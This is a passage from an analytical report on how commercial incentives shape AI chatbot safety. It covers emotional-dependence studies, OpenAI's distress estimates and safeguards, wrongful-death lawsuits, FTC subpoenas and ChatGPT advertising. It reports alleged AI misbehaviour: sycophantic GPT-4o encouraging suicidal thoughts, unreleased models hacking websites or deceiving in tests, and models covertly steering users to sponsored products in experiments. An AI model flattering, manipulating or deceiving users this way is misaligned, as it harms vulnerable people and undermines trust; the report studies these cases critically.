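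In the other study, a randomised trial titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice, which they had instructed to be warmer and more expressive. They also randomly assigned people either to choose their own topics or to receive a daily prompt on a personal or an impersonal subject.

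Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence (feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive). The table gives regression coefficients, which estimate how each final score varied with one factor, holding the others constant.

| Outcome | Scale | More daily use | Engaging voice instead of text |
|---|---|---|---|
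| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Contact with other people | 0–5 | −0.05 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but this is only a correlation. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot but not how long people used it, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

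The right-hand column is better evidence of cause. People spent 11% longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one (6.16 minutes a day compared with 5.56), but at typical levels of use they were slightly less dependent than people who typed. This doesn't support the simple view that a more engaging chatbot does more harm. The advantages of voice faded with heavier use, most clearly for the neutral voice.

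Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than conversations on topics the users chose themselves. Someone who asks ChatGPT to make every practical decision may depend on it without using emotional language, and software that looks for such language would miss that person.

Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Their mean age was 40. The trial therefore provides little evidence about teenagers or people who talk to ChatGPT for hours. Four of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in users returning daily. The team nevertheless suggested that a chatbot could become more distant as someone's use increased, and encourage that person to see other people.

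### How many people show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress and reported how much a new version of GPT-5 had improved on earlier models. City AM's *ChatGPT* based its estimate of 560,000 people on ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 800 million at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Good answers in automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
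|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% → 97% | 42% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers shouldn't be added together. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal or psychotic. The third row is different because it covers attachment to ChatGPT itself, which people couldn't have without the product.

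OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially, because detection errors have a large effect on counts of rare cases. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 504,000 people and wrongly flag about 799,000. More than 60% of its alarms would be false, and the apparent rate would be 0.16%, more than twice the true one. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it doesn't say how many in its post.

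The test scores are also easy to misread. OpenAI chose hard conversations, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide. But the automated tests score answers against the same written guides that OpenAI used to teach the model, which could inflate the scores. The clinicians are a more independent check, although OpenAI recruited them and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the August version of GPT-5, so their figures and the automated scores measure different improvements.

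More than 170 clinicians took part, writing ideal answers and rating ChatGPT's actual ones. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. It had released the April update without a standard test for sycophancy, so adding these tests substantially changed how it decided what to release.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) lists claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a family has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

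The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, in which it admitted that its systems sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and promised to make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. A week later, it announced a 120-day plan of improvements.

Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge brought the state cases into one proceeding, so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. There were 13 cases, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).

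A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a judge refused to halt his estate's suit while the state courts considered his mother's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

State governments then sued too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making false promises of safety, especially to parents. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits are closer to one legal argument than to eight separate investigations.

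The families' cases were still open on 1 December 2026, when KQED reported on them in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026). The courts have yet to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths and, if it did, whether OpenAI is liable. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement on the grounds that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

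The suits have already changed the economics of safety. A free user who comes to harm can now cost OpenAI years of litigation.

### Why GPT-4o stayed until 2026

Some users pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, many protested, and some said it felt like losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI had already made a less validating model the default when it restored GPT-4o for paying customers. This is the clearest sign in the episode that consumer revenue influenced its decisions. A more innocent explanation is that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o for writing or had built their work around it, and limiting it to subscribers kept down the cost of running an extra model. But OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4o after its own clinicians had found that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer bad answers in difficult conversations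 about suicide.

OpenAI reduced the risk by moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then the lawsuits had made the model a liability and few customers would miss it, so the timing is consistent with either a safety motive or a commercial one.

### How the safeguards work, and how often they fail

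OpenAI's first safeguard is the model's training. The company worked with clinicians to write detailed guides to recognizing distress and responding to it, then trained ChatGPT to follow them. If a user says they prefer ChatGPT to people, for example, the model should respond kindly and encourage human contact. OpenAI estimated that the October update cut answers that fell short of its guides by 65% in real conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. These are relative reductions, and OpenAI didn't publish the underlying failure rates, so outsiders can't work out how many bad answers remained.

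Separate software, called a classifier, looks for signs of acute distress during a conversation. When it finds them, ChatGPT can pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (September 2025) reported the plan. Reasoning models generally produce more tokens per answer, so routing conversations to them raises OpenAI's costs without bringing in more income from free or flat-fee users.

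Routing fails if the classifier misses the danger, which is more likely when warning signs are spread over many messages. OpenAI later added "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. If that holds in normal use, this safeguard does little harm to the company's popularity, unlike the removal of GPT-4o.

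Long conversations were a known weakness of ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, and ChatGPT gave just 1% of them a seriously bad answer, it would fail 12,000 people a week. The 1% is only an illustration, because real conversations are usually easier than the tests.

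OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can restrict some features and gets an alert if the system detects that the teenager may be in danger. These controls protect only teenagers whose parents set them up and who stay signed in to the linked account. In February 2026 OpenAI described "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figures for how many had linked accounts or how often the alerts were wrong. It was also preparing to let adults name a trusted contact who would receive similar alerts.

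OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026 to cover teenagers who haven't told it their age. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how old the account is and what times of day the person is active, and it applies stricter rules to anyone it classes as a minor. Adults it mistakes for minors lose some freedom and have to hand over personal information if they want to prove their age. If the system fails to identify a teenager, that user gets the adult version of ChatGPT.

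The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. Those minors would get the adult version. A company can lower the error rate by treating more uncertain cases as minors, but it then restricts more adults, many of whom are paying customers.

The same problem affected OpenAI's plan for adult content. In October 2025 Altman said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI postponed the feature, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The feature would have given adults another reason to subscribe, but it would also have increased OpenAI's legal risk whenever the age system mistook a teenager for an adult.

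### Emotional use of Claude

Anthropic published its own study of emotional use in June 2025. It used an automated tool to sort about 4.5 million conversations from Claude's free and individual paid accounts, and found that 2.9% were affective, meaning people wanted things like counselling, coaching, relationship advice or companionship. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

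Anthropic's 2.9% and OpenAI's 0.15% aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted conversations, including ordinary requests for career or relationship advice, while OpenAI counted people who showed signs of unhealthy attachment. The difference in the number of users matters far more. If 0.15% of each app's daily phone users in December 2025 were unhealthily attached, that would be about 3,750 people for Claude and 585,000 for ChatGPT.

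Claude's users also have to be at least 18, while ChatGPT accepts users from 13. Anthropic closes accounts that it finds belong to minors, but teenagers can lie about their age. The limit costs Anthropic little revenue, since teenagers buy few coding agents. OpenAI would lose many current users and future subscribers if it banned teenagers.

Anthropic's safeguards for adults resemble OpenAI's. When a classifier detects signs of suicide risk or self-harm, the user sees a banner with sources of human help. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that suggested a clear risk, but in 86% of longer test conversations. Like ChatGPT, Claude did worse in longer conversations, although the two labs' tests are too different to rank the models.

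### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first asked about emotional harm in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. The seven included OpenAI and Google's parent company, but not Anthropic.

A later investigation did include Anthropic. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, such as misleading them about a product, the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) traces the investigation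 to the summer.

The subpoenas followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Emotional reliance isn't mentioned in their reported scope. Anthropic therefore came under scrutiny under consumer protection law because of how its models behaved, even though it earns most of its money from businesses.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies, which the FTC didn't name, received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design. It had also warned them to expect disproportionate government attention, so politics may explain some of the pressure on it.

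### Users, lawsuits or revenue

OpenAI needed a much larger programme than Anthropic because it had a larger number of vulnerable users, but that doesn't explain the programme's timing. At the rates OpenAI later published, about 750,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have shown heightened attachment, yet OpenAI didn't add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests until October.

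Legal exposure explains the timing better. OpenAI published its admission on the day the Raines sued and its 120-day plan a week later. Parental controls followed within about a month of the suit, and the new standard tests within about two. But the joint study with MIT came out five months before the suit, and OpenAI introduced the reminders to take a break three weeks before it. OpenAI was already working on the problem, and some of the later measures must have been in development before the suit. The lawsuit probably sped up that work and made it harder to drop, though the press coverage of the suit could have had much the same effect.

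Direct revenue does not explain the safeguards well, since most ChatGPT users pay nothing and the safeguards cost money to run. It explains the delay in retiring GPT-4o much better. OpenAI's decision to shelve adult content suggests that legal and reputational risk can outweigh a new source of consumer income, at least when that income is uncertain.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it had far fewer vulnerable users and no similar wave of lawsuits. Its study appeared two months before the Raines sued OpenAI, so fear of a similar suit is unlikely to have prompted it. This is modest evidence that conviction or scientific interest also motivates safety work. But Anthropic published its test results for suicide and self-harm only after OpenAI's legal troubles had begun, when any company with a chatbot could see that a failure might lead to lawsuits.

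## Advertising in ChatGPT and Anthropic's refusal of it

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so until 2026 OpenAI could earn money from them only by persuading them to subscribe. On 16 January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in the United States on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription it launched there the same day. Users of the more expensive plans would see no ads.

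This was a reversal for Sam Altman. In May 2024 he had called ads mixed with AI answers "uniquely unsettling" and advertising a last resort, according to Storyboard18, an Indian marketing site. In January he justified the ads by citing the cost of computing power and the number of people who wanted to use AI without paying.

### From a US test to 89 countries

The test began on 9 February. Within six weeks ads were earning $100 million a year, on an annualized basis, from more than 600 advertisers, according to Newswav's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*. About 85% of users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. In May OpenAI opened Ads Manager, which lets small businesses buy ads without an agency. By mid-August it had expanded to eight more countries, and it then announced 31 European countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands across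 Europe* (2026).

On 31 August, OpenAI reported annualized ad revenue of $1 billion in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, it expanded ads to 26 more countries, for a total of 89, and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. The October figure counts everyone who had ever run a campaign, so it may include many who advertised once and stopped.

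OpenAI's goals were much higher, at $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). The 2026 goal is for revenue over the whole year, not a run rate. The run rate grew tenfold between late March and the end of August. If it kept growing at that pace until December, ads would bring in about $1.1 billion in 2026, less than half the goal.

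The 2030 goal is harder still. In August, ads were earning about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users. To earn $100 billion with the 1.2 billion users it had in October, OpenAI would need about $83 per user, nearly the price of a year of Go. It would have to find many more users, show many more ads or charge much more for each ad.

Charging more may be difficult. In *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, Rijo (2026) estimates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as Google's. One advertiser whose prices are known paid $1.72 per click. At $0.89 in sales per visit, an advertiser paying that price would take in about half of what it spent on clicks. One advertiser is weak evidence about prices, and OpenAI cites an online shop that earned three times its spending over 28 days. But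 advertisers who are still experimenting may pay prices that they won't tolerate for long.

### How OpenAI chooses and shows an ad

One system writes ChatGPT's answer while another reads the conversation and looks for ads. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for ads with similar numbers. A language model also interprets the conversation and suggests possible ads. Advertisers can supply "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations in which their product might be relevant.

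The candidates then compete in a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, as OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, calls it. OpenAI doesn't give the formula there, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $4 a click to reach someone planning a dinner party and has a relevance score of 0.5, while a grocer bids $3 and scores 0.8. The grocer wins by 2.4 to 2.0 despite its lower bid. It pays only what it needed to match its rival, which is 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click.

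The winning ad appears below the answer, under a label marking it as sponsored, with the advertiser's name, a headline, a short text and a picture. Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, and they can also have OpenAI show an ad to the people most likely to buy or sign up.

In January OpenAI described ads based on the current conversation, but by the start of the test it was also using past chats and earlier reactions to ads (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can switch personalization off, delete the data used for ads and ask why they are seeing a particular ad. Advertisers don't get users' conversations, memories or personal details, only totals such as the number of clicks. Shops can, however, send data to OpenAI by installing its tracking software, which reports purchases to the ad system. OpenAI also offers "custom audiences", a tool that on other platforms usually lets a business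 target people on its own customer lists.

OpenAI doesn't show ads to anyone who gives an age under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18. This protection fails when the age prediction system mistakes a minor for an adult. OpenAI also barred ads near sensitive or regulated topics, such as health, mental health and politics. In October it added that its safeguards help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The same announcement cited good results for WeightWatchers and a wellness brand. Their ads could have appeared in conversations about recipes rather than health, but these examples show how hard it is to say where a sensitive topic begins.

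People on the free tier can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day. Go subscribers don't have this option, so to avoid ads they have to move to a more expensive plan or drop to the free tier.

Two outside analyses indicate how common the ads are. Kitson (2026) reported in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* that the search marketing company SE Ranking entered 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and saw ads on 25% to 30% of the commercial ones, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* that ads appeared in 47% of American desktop users' chats about video games. These rates are for topics that attract advertisers, so the average for all conversations is presumably much lower.

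### What has changed since the test began

In January, OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would label ads and keep them separate. It also said that it did not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". PPC Land, a trade site for advertisers, connects the promise about answers to reports in December 2025 that OpenAI's models might favour sponsored content. OpenAI repeated that promise throughout the expansion, though the advertising changed a good deal.

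| | February 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where ads appear | Below answers | Also while ChatGPT generates an image, in a test with some US advertisers |
| What follows a click | The advertiser's page | In some tests, a conversation with the advertiser's own AI agent |
| Who can buy | Selected advertisers, through sales staff and agencies | Businesses in many countries, through Ads Manager |
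| What OpenAI says about answers | Ads do not influence them | Ads do not influence them |

OpenAI announced the agents, which it calls Sponsored Agents, in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Introducing them didn't break a promise, because OpenAI had suggested in January that people might soon be able to ask questions about an ad before buying. In October it let some advertisers use "negative phrases" to keep their ads away from wording they dislike. It also made deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

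### Anthropic's pledge and Altman's reply

Anthropic argued against ads in *Claude is a space to think*, published on 4 February 2026. The company promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude would not mention products for payment.

Anthropic argues that people reveal more to a chatbot than they would in a search query, and that an appreciable share of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal. Its example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can explore stress, habits and other causes, while one with ads also has an incentive to look for something to sell. Helping and selling often lead to the same advice, but when they don't, the user may be unable to tell which aim produced the advice.

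That part of the argument applies to ads that influence answers, which OpenAI had already ruled out. Anthropic also objects to ads kept separate from answers, because they give a company a reason to increase how long and how often people use the product, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising tends to spread once a company's revenue targets include it. Finally, it argues that researchers still poorly understand how the goals a model is trained on shape its behaviour, so adding commercial goals could have unpredictable results.

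Anthropic concedes that clearly labelled or opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems and that other companies could reasonably decide differently. It also leaves room to change its policy, promising to explain its reasons if it ever has to "revisit this approach". It wants Claude to make purchases for users who ask, but doesn't say in the post whether it would take a commission on them. A commission could give it an interest in what Claude recommends.

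The company then advertised the pledge during the Super Bowl, the most expensive advertising event on American television. The slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In one commercial, a man asks a chatbot, played by an actor, how to communicate better with his mother. He gets ordinary advice and then a pitch for a dating site for meeting older women.

Altman replied on X that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI would never run ads like that. He was right on this narrow point, since the commercials showed a sales pitch inside an answer and OpenAI had promised to keep ads separate from answers. His main argument was about access. He wrote that more people in Texas used ChatGPT for free than used Claude in the whole United States, and that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI also had to reach billions who couldn't pay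 for a subscription. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had made the same case in Davos two weeks earlier, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Friar said OpenAI's mission was to benefit all of humanity and not only "humanity who can pay".

### Who pays for free access

Altman is right that the two companies have different problems. Anthropic can pay for a few million free users out of its business revenue, whereas ChatGPT has more than a billion users and OpenAI loses money. But at the August rate, ads brought in about $250 million a quarter, less than a fortieth of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss from July to September. Investors and paying customers were still funding far more of the free use than advertisers were. ChatGPT had also been free for three years before it carried any ads. Advertising isn't yet what keeps ChatGPT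 free, though it may let OpenAI offer more free messages and better models, which would help people who can't pay.

Relying on advertisers to fund access for the poor is also difficult, because advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend. A user who can't afford $8 a month is usually worth little to them. Ads shown to richer users can subsidize poorer ones, but only if OpenAI chooses to spend the money that way.

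Anthropic's pledge cost it very little. OpenAI's $1 billion is about $2.56 a year for each person who used ChatGPT on a phone on an average day in December 2025. At the same rate, ads shown to Claude's much smaller audience would have earned Anthropic about $6.4 million a year. A 30-second slot in that year's Super Bowl cost more, about $8 million on average. Claude's users are unusually well paid and its audience has probably grown, but even ten times the $6.4 million would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter.

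The pledge is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic puts its users ahead of money. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same promise, because it brought publicity that made a rival look worse and reassured corporate customers who wouldn't want ads near their work. Users benefit whatever the motive. The pledge would be better evidence if Anthropic kept it after Claude gained hundreds of millions of free users.

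### Zoë Hitzig's objections

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned the day the ad test began. Two days later, Hitzig explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit* (2026).

Hitzig doesn't consider advertising immoral and accepts that AI is expensive to run. But people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God, often believing that it had no agenda, and Hitzig argues that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands or knows how to prevent. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later ones, because the company was creating strong financial reasons to override its own rules. Facebook had followed this course, first promising users control over their data and a vote on its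 policies, then dropping or weakening both.

After eight months of expansion, it is still unclear whether Hitzig was right. OpenAI has kept its wording on answers and labels, but it has quickly added ad formats and targeting tools. The $100 billion goal is a better reason to take the warning seriously than anything OpenAI has done so far, because it would be hard to earn the required $83 per user from an occasional ad card below an answer.

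Hitzig also rejects the choice between ads and a service only for the rich, and proposes three alternatives. The first is a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI to do valuable work pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else. American telephone companies pay into a similar fund for rural and poor households. The second is to accept advertising but give binding power over how the company uses personal data to an independent body that includes users' representatives. The third is to put users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in the users' interest. A Swiss cooperative already lets its members decide who may use their health data.

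The cross-subsidy currently looks affordable. Businesses bring in about half of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion, so a 4% surcharge on them would replace the $1 billion from ads if no customer left. But some would leave, because AI companies compete hard on price. The telephone fund works because the law makes every carrier contribute, and an AI fund would probably need a similar law. An AI fund also couldn't replace anything close to $100 billion in ad revenue.

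Independent oversight and a data trust would restrict advertising but would not replace its income. They address a weakness in OpenAI's principles, which are company policy that OpenAI can rewrite. The FTC can already act against a business that misleads consumers, but it would struggle to do so if OpenAI openly changed its terms first.

### Whether separate ads still reward longer use

Keeping the ad system separate from the answer system stops a sponsor from buying a better mention in a particular answer, but it doesn't affect how OpenAI trains its next model or chooses between candidates. The flattering update of April 2025 did well in its A/B test partly because people came back to it more often. If OpenAI ran the same test today, those extra visits would also mean the winning version showed more ads, even though no advertiser had influenced its answers. OpenAI's promise not to optimize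 for time spent doesn't cover return visits.

The incentive is weaker than Anthropic suggests, though, because of how ChatGPT's ads work. Most campaigns aim for clicks or purchases, so OpenAI usually earns money when someone leaves for a shop, and another hour of conversation may earn it nothing. Long conversations about loneliness or distress should carry no ads if the exclusions work. OpenAI was also looking for buyers for unused ad space in November, so extra conversation was adding to a supply it couldn't sell.

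Advertising rewards frequent use, especially for shopping. A company in OpenAI's position gains if people consult ChatGPT about every purchase and if conversations drift towards things they could buy. The pressure to lengthen use would grow if demand for ads caught up with the space available, as OpenAI hopes it will. Even if ads are kept separate from answers, the company could be tempted to make answers less complete or neutral, because a complete, neutral comparison of running shoes gives the user less reason to click on the ad below it.

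Outsiders could check for these effects if OpenAI published comparisons of people with and without ads, such as whether their answers differ or whether those with ads have longer conversations. In March OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of trust and said that few people dismissed ads, but it gave no figures. A low dismissal rate could also mean that people ignored the ads.

### Experiments with ads inside answers

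Researchers have mostly studied chatbots that work the sponsor's message into the answer itself, unlike ChatGPT's ads. *AdSteer* (2026) describes two simple ways to do this. One puts the ads into the model's instructions and lets the model decide whether to use them. The other generates a normal answer, then inserts an advertising sentence where it interrupts the text least. Other language models score the results, partly on how natural the ad sounds, so such benchmarks can't show how people respond.

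In *Ads that talk back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues gave 179 participants a chatbot with no ads, with unlabelled personalized ads or with labelled ones. Participants had trouble noticing the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. Satisfaction ratings would therefore not have revealed the problem, much as they failed to reveal flattery.

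Hidden promotion can also change what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 people to pick a book from a large online catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored sponsorship would pick one about 20% of the time. People picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with sponsored placement in the search engine, and 61.2% of the time when the chatbot tried to persuade them. Most didn't notice the steering, and a "sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce its effect. The stakes were low, and people might resist more when choosing a car or a mortgage.

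Models often steer users towards sponsored products when instructed to favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models instructions that gently favoured a sponsor and then had them help users book flights. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a majority recommended the sponsored flight although it cost about twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so 83% of the time. When users had already decided what they wanted, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 94% of cases. *Just Ask for a Table* also found that users could defeat the sponsored recommendations in 12 models by asking for a comparison table, which took about thirty tokens.

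The experiments suggest that if a company stopped keeping ads separate from answers, many models would probably promote the sponsor and most users wouldn't notice, which makes the separation more valuable. They don't show that ChatGPT favours its advertisers, because Wu and colleagues told the models about the sponsor, while OpenAI says that its ads have no influence on answers.

Evidence about the real ads comes mainly from OpenAI's commercial partners. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, the measurement company WorkMagic found a statistically significant increase in sales for the wellness brand Dose, with 67% of the additional purchases coming from new customers. This result shows that a ChatGPT ad can sell a product, but not that the ad misled anyone.

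Sponsored Agents are much closer to the laboratory experiments. A user who clicks on the ad starts talking to an AI that works for the seller, in the app where they are used to getting neutral advice. The Next Web (2026) had warned in April that conversational ads could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried. OpenAI's promise of independent answers covers ChatGPT but not the sponsor's agent, so users have to rely on noticing the label. Labels made little difference to the people choosing books.

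## Claude Code and Anthropic's reliance on customers who pay by use

Anthropic gave up little by refusing advertisements, because most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, extended the accounts in its share prospectus to the end of September. The research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the filing, puts metered use at $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions at $6.9 billion, or 21%.

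### Who pays Anthropic

The metered share was 83% in 2025, according to *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a summary of the prospectus by the Chinese business site Huxiu. It fell to 80% in the first half of 2026 and, by subtraction, to about 78% in the third quarter. Subscriptions have therefore grown slightly faster than metered use, but many customers pay both ways. A company on the self-service Enterprise plan, for example, pays $20 a month for each employee's seat plus API prices for all their usage.

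Large customers bring in most of the money. The table covers the 12 months to September 2026 and uses Sacra's figures. The averages and the smaller customers' revenue are calculated from those figures.

| Spending over 12 months | Customers | Revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $100,000 | About 11,900 | $26.1 billion (74%) | $2.2 million |
| Less than $100,000 | About 40 million | $9.2 billion (26%) | $230 |

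A year earlier, only 950 customers had spent $100,000, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 11,900 include "prosumers", professionals who buy for themselves, as well as companies. About 250 customers spent more than $10 million each.

The five largest customers supplied a quarter of revenue over the nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion each. Their share was falling, and was 21% in the third quarter. Anthropic had once depended on even fewer customers. In August 2025, two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for $1.2 billion of its $4 billion in annualized revenue, according to a VentureBeat report cited in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (Willison, 2026).

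Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. It includes customers who cut back or left, but excludes new ones. Suppose three companies each spent $100,000 last year. If one now spends $2.5 million, one spends $200,000 and one has left, their combined spending has risen from $300,000 to $2.7 million. Net revenue retention is then 900%, even though one of the three left.

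Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If the 900% retention held across the whole business, customers Anthropic already had a year earlier would account for nearly 75% of that revenue. In June, before Anthropic disclosed the figure, analysts at PitchBook (2026) had estimated retention at only 140% to 170%.

High retention shows that customers found more work for Claude, but it doesn't mean they have to stay. At the end of September, customers had contracted to buy $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic hadn't yet delivered, which was less than it had earned in the previous three months. A Morningstar analyst described the revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual.

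### How coding became the main product

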